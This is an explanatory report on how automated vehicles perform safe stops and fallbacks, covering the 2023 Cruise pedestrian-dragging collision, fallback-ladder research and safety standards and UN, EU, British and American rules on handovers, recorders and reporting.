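When a driver doesn't take over or a remote operator doesn't answer, the car has to stop by itself. The braking and steering that bring it to a minimal risk condition are called a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on what should happen after such stops, lists three kinds of cause for them: a fault, the edge of the ODD, and something the designers didn't expect.

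Despite its name, a minimal risk manoeuvre need not leave the car at the lowest available risk after it stops, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre. Such a car may still end up somewhere safe, but by chance.

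### Choosing a place to stop

A car can stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or kerb, or drive on slowly to a better place such as a car park. Driving further gets it out of traffic but requires more from a system that may be failing.

The hard shoulder is usually the safest place to stop, especially on a motorway, according to *Automated vehicles*, and stopping in lane is less dangerous in town than on a motorway. The speed of the traffic behind explains much of the difference. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 139 metres to stop from 110 km/h, but about 33 metres from 40 km/h. A stationary car just beyond a bend is therefore much more dangerous on a motorway than on a city street.

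A faulty car disrupts the traffic behind it less if it leaves its lane before braking. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) compared this with braking in the lane first, which opened a larger gap in the traffic that the vehicles behind took longer to close. But a car can leave its lane first only if it can still steer and detect the space beside it.

At a junction, even hard braking may be wrong. If a turning car is already across another car's path, stopping leaves it there. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) examines a turning car that may collide with another going straight on, and works out the conditions under which each response, including stopping as quickly as possible, is safe. The planner can then pick a response whose conditions hold.

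The cost rule also applies here. Suppose a car on a motorway loses a camera. Pulling over has a 0.1% chance of causing a collision, while stopping in the lane and waiting for a recovery crew has a 0.5% chance. If the collisions would be equally bad, the car should pull over. If the fault also affects the steering and raises the risk of pulling over to 1%, the car should stop in its lane.

Some of the harm falls on people nowhere near the car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles, buses and trams. During a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Passengers also complicate the choice of where to stop. A wheelchair user may be unable to get out beside a high kerb, and a car that finds a dropped kerb may not notice construction equipment blocking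 it.

### What has to keep working

The available stops depend on what the fault has left intact. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults in five "degraded states", which Cruise (2024) described in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

| State | What the car can still do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive normally, with a harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
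| 2 | Drive safely under stricter limits | Completes the trip and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Drive, but less reliably | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Drive on its backup system | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Brake, with its main driving functions gone | Stops quickly in its lane |

As a car loses more of its functions, it has to stop in less safe places. Even the simplest stop requires working brakes, power for them and a computer to command them, so a backup that shares the main system's power supply is of little use if that supply fails. Pulling over also requires steering, a view to the side and rear, and accurate information about where the edge of the road is.

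The scheme has a gap because it ranks only malfunctions. A car whose parts all work may still misclassify what has just happened to it and choose a stop that suits a different situation.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody in it and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the following seconds for Cruise from the car's data:

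| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
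| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's software estimated the severity of a collision from the kind of object and the side of the car that was hit. A severe collision led to an emergency stop, and a milder one to a stop in the outermost lane. Just before impact, the relevant lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and had the car move to the outermost lane to stop.

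The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on to find a better one.

Cruise's software had lost track of what the object was, but after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. Better recognition of pedestrians would therefore not have changed this response. A rule against moving after hitting a possible person would have kept the car still, regardless of where the software placed the point of impact.

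The car paused for only a twentieth of a second before pulling over. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, even if it blocks the road, and should not move until it has located everyone, including anyone underneath. He suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars may have encouraged the company to clear the lane quickly. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

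A rough calculation supports waiting. Suppose blocking the lane for a few minutes does 50 units of harm and dragging a person does 1,000,000. Moving is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.005%, or one in 20,000. An estimate based on a raised leg seems unlikely to justify that much confidence.

Waiting also lets people who can see more decide what to do next. When the car finally stopped, one of its tyres was on the woman's leg. The emergency crew told the remote staff to keep the car in place until they had freed her, which no general rule about clearing the road would have required.

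Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. The defect was that a car might try to pull over when it should remain stationary, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing record from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Cruise told NHTSA that its updated software would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA closed the case.

California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. Staff played or tried to play the full video, but in most of the meetings they did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

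Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and its lawyers did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, in a comment for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. These are good reasons to be careful with the report's account of who knew what. They matter less for the sequence of events on the road, which is based on the car's own recordings, although the published version of Exponent's analysis has many redactions.

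### Should a safe stop involve people?

In June 2026, Tandon and colleagues argued that minimal risk conditions rest on the mistaken assumption that everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. A police officer may need the car to move at once, which a human driver would understand from a wave or a shout. They want cars to recognise who has authority at a scene, follow spoken instructions, and accept guidance from remote staff when the usual rules don't suit the situation.

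The technology for following a person's instructions is immature. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time, but under controlled conditions and from a limited set of gestures. A car must also decide whether to trust the person. The ability to follow instructions would create a new danger if anyone in a bright jacket could order the car to pull over. Tandon and colleagues accept that a car would have to check both the source and the safety of an instruction.

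Tandon and colleagues' evidence shows that stopping can do harm, but it supports their remedy less strongly. Their main table has eleven entries, which they acknowledge is a small sample, and it can't show how often stops go well. Some entries are about cars that moved when they shouldn't have, including the Cruise car and one that drove away from police officers. They describe a car's sudden stop further harming a pedestrian, apparently in the Cruise collision, but that car dragged her while trying to pull over. For the Austin storm, they recommend choosing a better place to stop, which requires no conversation with anyone.

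Automated cars need a fallback that works without human help, mainly because people may be unavailable or unable to respond in time. Remote staff could not have responded in the twentieth of a second before the Cruise car moved off. Networks fail, a driver may not respond within the required ten seconds, and hundreds of cars can need help at once, as the San Francisco power cut showed. The definition of Level 4 requires such a fallback, and the UN's 2026 rules include a similar requirement.

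Each argument is right about a different moment. The car must be able to brake to a stop without help. Once it has stopped, there is often time to ask a person to judge whether moving it would help traffic or hurt someone. In *Automated vehicles*, the remote operator does much the same job, checking whether a car that has stopped in its lane can reach the shoulder or rejoin traffic. There is less time when the car is blocking an ambulance, so it makes sense to let the ambulance crew instruct the car directly.

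### Stop, recover, replan, ask

A fallback ladder is a fixed order of responses for when the normal planner has no acceptable action. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose one for robots in general. A learned model ranks possible actions, and a separate set of fixed rules rejects any that could cause a collision or exceed the robot's physical limits. If the rules reject them all, the robot goes through four steps:

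1. It stops, using a braking manoeuvre that its developers have verified in advance.
2. It reverses a short way to the last position where it had an acceptable action.
3. It replans, with more candidate actions over a shorter period.
4. It asks a human to take control and saves its recent observations for analysis.

The robot is meant to try each step in turn until one succeeds. The first step, stopping, should always be available, so success must mean more than standing still, or the robot would never try the later steps.

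To keep the stop available, the rules also reject any action that would leave the robot unable to brake safely. For a car that can see 40 metres ahead and brakes at 5 m/s², this means staying below 72 km/h, or slower if there is any delay before braking. The rule has to apply throughout the drive, because a car that is already going too fast when something fails won't have enough distance to stop.

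The second step suits a robot in an empty corridor better than a car, because reversing in traffic is dangerous and any movement after a collision may be dangerous too. A car that may have hit someone should go directly from stopping to asking a human.

Zhong and colleagues also propose reporting how often a robot reaches each rung, because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping constantly is useless. In their simulations of robot arms, a controller that chose at random among the actions the rules allowed had collisions in 7% of runs, compared with 9% for a controller that used the learned ranking without the rules. But the random controller completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22% of runs.

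The same figures would be useful for robotaxis. Two fleets might each have one collision per million kilometres, while one stops in a traffic lane 20 times over that distance and the other 2,000 times. But the counts would need to be reported with outcomes. Otherwise, Cruise's pull-over would appear as a quick recovery without human help, with no record of what happened during it.

The experiments support the full design less strongly. With both the ranking and the rules, the success rate was seven percentage points higher than with the rules alone, but only three points higher than with the ranking alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures for missed collisions are also odd. Zhong and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of collisions on one set of data, so a random detector should miss about 10% on another, but they report that it missed 88%.

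### Training a model to stop

Most driving models learn from examples of driving, few of which involve giving up halfway. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied a similar problem in simulated robot arms in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026). Some models that had learned not to start a forbidden task, such as turning on a stove, still completed it if they took control partway through. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

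To fix this, they took demonstrations of the forbidden task and replaced every arm movement with a command to stay still. The gripper kept doing what it was doing at that moment, so a closed gripper stayed closed. They then trained the model on these altered examples and on unaltered demonstrations of permitted tasks, giving both equal weight.

The researchers tested the result by letting the original model begin a forbidden task and then switching to the retrained one. The original model completed the task in 99.7% of runs when it stayed in control, and the retrained model completed it in 1.3%. The share of runs with a drop or similar incident fell from 12.1% to zero. A simpler method, which trained the model to avoid the forbidden actions without giving it others to take instead, cut completion to 12.2% but raised incidents to 16.3%.

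Success on permitted tasks fell only slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9% on one set and from 94.2% to 93.1% on another. Without the unaltered demonstrations, success fell to zero because the model had learned to stay still regardless of the task.

The absence of incidents is limited evidence of safety because Liu and colleagues chose only tasks in which a scripted command to hold still already prevented incidents, but also completion of the task. They used a single training seed and did not test on a physical robot.

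A moving car can't simply hold still, so a driving model's training examples would need a suitable braking path for every moment of a manoeuvre. The right path halfway across a junction, for example, differs from the right one before it. The test is easier to apply to cars than the training method. Developers could interrupt a driving model in the middle of turns, merges and pull-overs, as well as checking whether it declines to begin them. A 1.3% failure rate is still far too high for a last resort, so a model trained to stop would need a separate backup braking system that works even when the model is wrong.

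## What safety standards and laws require

When an automated car encounters traffic lights that are out, its manufacturer can have three separate duties: make the car hand over or stop safely, justify the confidence on which the car bases that decision, and monitor in service whether that confidence was warranted. Most rules are fairly detailed about handing over and stopping, but manufacturers can usually choose how to justify the car's confidence. No major standard or regulation sets a numerical requirement for how well calibrated a failure score must be.

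Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory, but a manufacturer that ignores a well-known standard will find it harder to persuade an approval authority or a court that its car is safe.

### When something breaks

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. If the system is required to request help early enough before a dark junction, the hazard is that a fault, such as a computer crash, blocks or delays the request.

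Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs up to S3, for injuries that may be fatal. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, up to E4, for situations that occur on nearly every drive. Controllability is the share of drivers or other people involved who could avoid the harm. It is C1 if at least 99% could, C2 if at least 90% could and C3 if fewer could. The three ratings together determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, the strictest.

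A side-on collision at the junction could kill someone, so the severity is S3. If most drivers encounter traffic lights that are out a few times a year, the exposure is E2. The controllability is C3 because the driver is watching a film. Together, these ratings give ASIL B. If drivers encountered such lights on nearly every drive, the result would be ASIL D, for which the standard's target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

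The closest equivalent in ISO 26262 to *h*, the human's chance of failure in the cost rule, is controllability. The earlier rough estimate for older drivers who were reading was that 50% would have control after four seconds and 92% after seven. A fault that left them seven seconds instead of four might therefore count as C2, which would lower the level from B to A. This optimistically assumes that a driver who has regained control can also avoid the collision.

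In the San Francisco power cut, however, nothing in the cars had broken. ISO 26262 gives little guidance for cases where every component works but the software still misjudges the junction. The standard uses "calibration" for parameters that engineers adjust after building the software, not for probabilities.

A proposal from June 2026 would add explicit declarations of calibration to work under ISO 26262. Each declaration would need to give the calibration error near the threshold at which the system asks a human to take over, because an overall figure can hide that error. It would also need to list the places, weather and software version it covers. The declaration might fit better under a different standard, since a working network with a misleading confidence score isn't faulty in the usual sense of ISO 26262.

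### When nothing breaks

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses harm a system can cause without a fault, because its sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. A circumstance that exposes such a weakness is called a triggering condition. An example is traffic lights that are out, with a police officer outside the cameras' view. Developers have to identify these conditions, decide how much risk is acceptable, test the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for ones they don't.

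If a developer accepts at most one harmful missed request in 10,000 dark junctions, its cars would have to cross about 30,000 of them without such a miss to show with 95% confidence that they meet this limit. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power cut, so reaching 30,000 would take four or five power cuts of that size. Even then, the evidence would fall short of 95% confidence, because many cars crossed the same junctions and remote assistants had confirmed some of the crossings.

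ISO 21448 implies that a failure score must be calibrated, but it doesn't specify how accurately. A developer that relies on the score to keep risk within the accepted level has to show that the score is high enough at the junctions where the car would fail.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies similar ideas to components that use machine learning. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full standard. Much of the document concerns data. For the dark junction, developers would specify that the training and test images include dark traffic lights by day and by night, in rain, and with and without an officer. A failure probe is also a machine-learning component, so it needs its own requirements and test data. Those requirements could naturally include a calibration limit tied to the conditions in the data.

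ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, deals with the design and testing of whole Level 3 and Level 4 systems. At the level of the whole system, requesting help in time means requesting it far enough ahead. If a remote assistant takes ten seconds to answer, a car approaching at 50 km/h travels 139 metres while it waits and needs another 24 metres to stop, braking at 4 m/s². It must therefore send its request 163 metres before the point where it must stop, or slow down earlier. The system can still fail even if every component meets its own requirement, because an answer that takes ten seconds in tests may take five minutes in a power cut.

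UL 4600, from the American standards body UL, covers how to argue that an automated vehicle is safe. Koopman, who criticised the handling of the San Francisco power cut, led its writing. The developer produces a safety case, a set of claims with an argument and evidence for each. The standard lists what the safety case must address but sets no pass mark for the car's driving.

A claim that the car asks for help in time at dark junctions would depend on four smaller claims: the car recognises dark lights, its failure score is calibrated there, the request gets through, and someone answers before the car has to stop. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. In the earlier table, the software predicted nine failures in 1,800 crossings, but there were 54. An indicator comparing these figures would have shown that the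 calibration claim was false.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that there are two because they fall under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement among countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. These countries, which include Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China.

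Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, whereas the GTR is a template for national rules. Under the procedure in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of a new GTR, and must explain in writing if it concludes that it can't. For now, the GTR imposes no legal duty on American manufacturers.

Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so, after which the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day. An AFP report in The Korea Herald also quoted the secretary of the UN working party as expecting January 2027, but UN News expected the regulation to take effect roughly a month after the vote.

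AFP counts 62 parties, so it would take 13 objections to block the regulation. That is unlikely, since more than half the parties took part in the June vote and every one that took part agreed. But a country that objects, or gives notice that it won't yet apply the regulation, is not bound by it.

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, both texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on three requirements for manufacturers. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, meaning organised and audited processes for managing safety throughout the product's life. They must also submit a safety case, and they must monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find. According to Mondaq, these duties extend to suppliers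 and software developers.

### Handing over and stopping under the new rules

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, says that when a feature needs a fallback user (type ADSF-1), the system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

Some regulators think the wording leaves too much open. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, submitted a series of amendments for a meeting in October, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. Several would add or spell out duties that the older Regulation 157 already contains for Level 3 motorway systems:

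| Proposed for the 2026 rules | Regulation 157 |
|---|---|
| Signal the handover through more than one sense, and escalate if the user doesn't respond | Visual signal plus sound or vibration, stronger after four seconds at the latest |
| Suspend films and similar activities on the car's own equipment when the handover starts | Already required |
| Fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the user isn't engaged when the time runs out | Stopping manoeuvre, after at least ten seconds |
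| Reduce the system's control gradually as the user takes over | Gradual reduction of steering support allowed |

The proposals also go beyond Regulation 157 in places. The system could take back full control if the user wasn't driving safely. A user would count as engaged only if physically in a position to operate the controls and responding appropriately to the handover. The gaze condition would be looser, allowing the user to look at several areas relevant to driving instead of a single one. Another amendment would make clear that an early notice to get ready does not start the handover procedure. A car could then give such a notice when its uncertainty is close to the threshold, without reducing the time the driver has to take over.

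The amendments show that their sponsors find the text unclear, but the UN may not adopt them. Still, the global rules cover far more capable systems than Regulation 157, so it is odd that they need amendments to match it on these points.

The January draft of the GTR included a duty of "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States. Under that rule, the Cruise car would not have moved off after the collision to pull over with a woman underneath it.

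The Alliance objects that such agents may be far away, and on a country road a damaged car could block a lane for a long time. But the earlier rough calculation favoured staying put unless the car was almost certain that nobody was underneath, so the draft sets the right priority. The final wording of Regulation 185 may differ, since UN experts amended its fallback requirements shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

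Regulators have not settled what a mitigated risk condition involves. A British paper for the October meeting lists open questions about how to define it, how to assess its risk and what the manufacturer must do afterwards. In April, experts dropped a planned explanation of one clause because they had not fully explored how fallback differs between features with and without a fallback user, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

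Another British paper proposes four categories of remote help: disabling a feature from a distance, observing a fleet, remote assistance and remote driving. The group would first agree on definitions without adding any duties, and might later consider requirements for how a car must behave when expected remote support does not come. Hundreds of cars were in that position in San Francisco in December 2025, so such a rule should not have to wait for the definitions of the other categories.

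### Justifying the car's confidence

The draft GTR's general safety requirement is that the system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance supports adopting the GTR but objects that the text doesn't define this driver or explain how a manufacturer would show that its system is as good.

The objection is sound. Suppose drivers overall fail at four in 10,000 dark junctions, and sober, attentive drivers fail at two. A car that fails at three is safer than drivers overall but less safe than sober, attentive ones. Its manufacturer might also average its performance over the whole operational design domain (ODD), so that excellent driving on open roads makes up for poor driving at dark junctions.

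The UN's guidance on the human benchmark is still in draft. Under proposed wording summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the benchmark. They could compare the system with data on real drivers, define the expected behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and the authorities would not presume that any one approach is better. Data on real drivers would need careful selection and interpretation.

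The guidance explains the rules "without introducing new obligations" and could be formally adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If both dates hold, Regulation 185 will apply for over a month before the guidance is final.

These rules require calibration only by implication. To establish in a safety case that the car asks for help when it should, a manufacturer has to show that the score behind the request is reliable, at least near the threshold. But an authority could accept a weak argument. In September, a British paper pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

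Both texts also require credible evidence from simulation. The Alliance objects that these clauses cover even the qualifications of the people who run the simulator, but set no benchmark for when validation is sufficient. If so, an authority could find it easier to reject a test over the operators' qualifications than over the car's poor performance.

Mondaq lists a ban on self-modifying AI among the new requirements. Authorities could interpret this as ruling out the failure probe that refits its last layer after every run. Developers would then have to refit the probe themselves and release it as an update.

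For the October meeting, Japan asked the group to examine systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It noted that such a model's behaviour is hard to explain or reproduce, and that the cause of a crash is hard to find. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, a set of company processes for data, model development, testing and changes, partly so that manufacturers would not need a new approval for every model update.

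Faster updates would help when they fix a dangerous fault. But in the robot-arm experiment, a failure probe performed barely better than chance after the task and software changed. If authorities stop requiring re-approval, the company's change process should at least include recalibrating every score used to decide whether to ask for help.

### Monitoring after approval

The duty to monitor vehicles in service will apply to every manufacturer with an approval under Regulation 185. The European Commission has tested possible indicators on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. Both indicators help detect dangerous driving, but neither would reveal needless requests or slow replies, because a car that blocks a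 dark junction while it waits for an answer may never come close to another vehicle.

### The EU, Britain and China

The EU already has binding rules for driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of the automated driving system in fully automated vehicles. Approval authorities or their technical services assess each system against the regulation's specifications. The regulation allows for a remote operator who can intervene but not drive. The 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex adds separate specifications for automated valet parking. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview written before the vote on the UN regulation, predicted that the EU would incorporate that regulation soon after its adoption.

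Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is also binding, though much of the scheme depends on later regulations. Its benchmark for automated driving is careful and competent human drivers. Its "user-in-charge" is the person who must be able to take over, and its "transition demand" is a takeover request. The request must leave the user enough time to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must respond safely if the user does nothing. While the vehicle drives itself, the user is generally not liable for how it drives, but this protection ends when the time to respond runs out.

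The length of the takeover period therefore has legal as well as practical consequences. If a manufacturer shortened it from ten seconds to seven, responsibility would pass to the user three seconds earlier. By the rough estimate for older drivers who were reading, 8% would not yet have control when responsibility passed, instead of 1.2%. For vehicles with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed operators, so that a named company is responsible for what happens when the vehicle needs help.

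China is preparing a mandatory national standard. At a UN meeting in January, its delegate described a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. The draft UN guidance also refers to two Chinese standards, one on functional safety and one on the safety of the intended functionality. Both are only recommended, as the "T" in "GB/T" indicates.

### Remote staff in the United States

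As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. American law also makes the GTR hard to copy. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, because manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval. The Alliance argues that a safety case and a safety management system concern a company's internal processes, and belong in a different kind of regulation, if they should be regulated at all.

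NHTSA, the federal regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible topics, and the comment period runs for a year. One possible chapter would cover remote assistance and operational oversight, but companies would not have to follow it. No federal standard therefore covers the delays, request rates and mistakes that Senator Markey asked seven companies about.

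California has required a communication link between driverless test cars and a remote operator since 2018. Since July 2026, state law has also required manufacturers to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and to keep their cars out of an area when officials order it. Such an order could help in a power cut if officials send it before the cars get stuck. San Francisco's dispatchers found during the city's power cut that a telephone line helps only if someone answers it.

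A 2025 Texas law requires driverless vehicles to have state authorisation and to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning a safe stop, if the driving system fails. That requirement would not have prevented the school bus error in Austin, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

### Who should set the threshold?

The best argument for letting the manufacturer set the threshold is that no single legal figure would suit every situation. The cost rule gave a threshold of 0.03% where a failure could be catastrophic and 1.02% at a quiet junction. Any legal figure would also become outdated whenever cars or remote staff improved.

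The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports the draft GTR's focus on performance rather than prescriptive requirements. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, contrasts the safety case with a single performance metric.

The manufacturer chooses every number in the calculation and saves money if the threshold is high. In the first example, a human fails twice in 10,000 cases, a request costs 10 and a failure costs 100,000, which gives a threshold of 0.0003. If the company instead values a failure at 20,000, because insurance and other people bear the rest, and a request at 20, because assistants are scarce, the threshold rises to 0.0012. The car then carries on at up to four times the former failure probability, although neither its driving nor its assistants have changed. Under an outcome-based rule,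 an authority might learn of this only if the safety case set out the calculation.

Fixed numbers sometimes work in safety rules. Regulation 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over, which works reasonably well because human reaction times change little from one car model to the next. A fixed limit could also work for how long a car waits for remote help, after which it must have a safe course of action that does not depend on an answer.

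A better rule would let manufacturers choose the threshold but require them to disclose how serious they assumed each kind of error to be, the resulting thresholds, and the failure rates observed above and below them. Calibration is well suited to the Alliance's request for "objective, scenario-based performance metrics and acceptance criteria", because an authority can check, without understanding the network, whether crossings with a score of 1% fail about 1% of the time.

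Checking scores against what happens on ordinary roads is more difficult than running fixed test scenes, but it is much harder for manufacturers to game, as long as they can't choose which cases to report. Manufacturers could tune their cars to fixed scenes, so a car might recognise every dark junction in the test and still miss one in another city.

By the earlier calculation, however, such a check needs thousands of failures to verify a limit of 0.1% on missed ones. A manufacturer with a good system won't have that many from the road when it applies for approval, so the authority will have to rely largely on simulation at first and require the manufacturer to keep checking the scores once the cars are in service.

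## Recording handovers and checking calibration on the road

To check whether crossings with a score of 1% fail about 1% of the time, an authority needs records of both the scores and the outcomes. Cars approved under UN Regulation 157 already carry a recorder for handovers, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). It records how the system and the driver interacted, which helps establish who was in charge at a given moment, but it stores only part of the data needed for a calibration check.

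### What the recorder stores

In the United Nations text of Regulation 157, the recorder must make an entry when

- the system switches on or off, including how the driver switched it off;
- the system issues a takeover request, with one of eight causes;
- the system weakens or suppresses the driver's input;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends;
- the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre;
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure, or sets off its separate crash recorder.

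The recorder also logs lane changes, but it is required to keep most of these entries only if an event such as a collision follows within 30 seconds.

The eight causes are a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, a driver who has left the seat or unbuckled, a system failure, and three actions by the driver (braking, accelerating and using the indicator). "Unplanned event" covers roadworks, bad weather and a fallen load, so an engineer couldn't tell from these entries whether handover requests come too late at roadworks.

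Each entry records the date and the time to the second, and the software version at that moment must be identifiable. The clock may be wrong by up to a second. If the recorder puts a request at 12:00:00 and the driver's takeover at 12:00:03, the true delay could be from about one to five seconds, unless the clock was wrong by the same amount both times. That is too imprecise for studying takeover times, which averaged 2.72 seconds in the earlier meta-analysis, but usually good enough to show whether the driver took over within ten seconds. In Britain, the user's legal protection ends when the time to respond runs out, so a one-second error could decide a close case.

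When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote in the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. A recorder of that size would fill up in 42 minutes if it stored one decision a second, so it can't also hold every decision not to request a handover.

Investigators must be able to read the data through the car's standard diagnostic port, even after a serious crash or without the main power supply. The manufacturer must protect the data against tampering. National and regional laws determine who may see the data.

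### Fourteen seconds of images

The 2026 UN rules also cover vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat. Under the guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder stores time-stamped events such as switching on and off, leaving the ODD, and fallback responses. After a trigger such as a collision, it also stores the vehicle's motion and sensor information over time. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April the experts working on the recording rules agreed to make camera images mandatory in Regulation 185, from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. Proposals in May and June set the same interval for the GTR.

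Fourteen seconds of images would cover some crashes fully and others only in part. In Tempe, the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the images would have covered everything from that point on. The Cruise car came to rest 8.8 seconds after its impact, so the images would have shown the start of the dragging but not the end.

Seven seconds of images before a crash may not reach back to the takeover request. If a driver has ten seconds to respond and the car crashes when that time runs out, the images begin three seconds after the request. An investigator would know that the car issued a request but could not see the scene that triggered it.

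A bigger gap is that many bad handovers don't trigger a recording. In Austin, the car passed the school bus because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, but the driving system apparently stayed on throughout and the car hit nothing. Unless a question to an assistant counts as an event, the recorder might have no record of it, and investigators would depend on the company's own logs.

Manufacturers may store the data on or off the vehicle, but others must be able to retrieve them through a publicly available standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. If a vehicle has manual controls, its display must also show when the system was switched on and off, though data-protection rules may restrict access to the exact times.

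### What manufacturers must report

Under the 2026 rules, manufacturers must also report certain occurrences to the authorities. These include a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when necessary, a failure to meet the regulation's requirements, a performance problem that poses an unreasonable risk, and a maintenance or repair problem.

The guidance on this list is still disputed. In an April proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE points out that the text does not require a report when a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, or comes into conflict with other road users on the way there. On that reading, the Cruise car's pull-over would not count as a failure to reach such a condition, because the car did stop. The collision might still be reportable under another heading.

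Another proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would delete "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because the automated vehicle does not cause every collision and cannot avoid them all. That is reasonable for assigning blame but unhelpful for checking calibration, because a developer needs to count the failures before deciding whose fault they were.

A badly calibrated score might count as a performance problem. Proposed wording at GlobalAutoRegs would cover degradation "beyond expected variability" that affects the system's ability to drive within its ODD. The same proposal would delete a reference to reduced safety margins, which would often reveal a drifting score before anyone was hurt.

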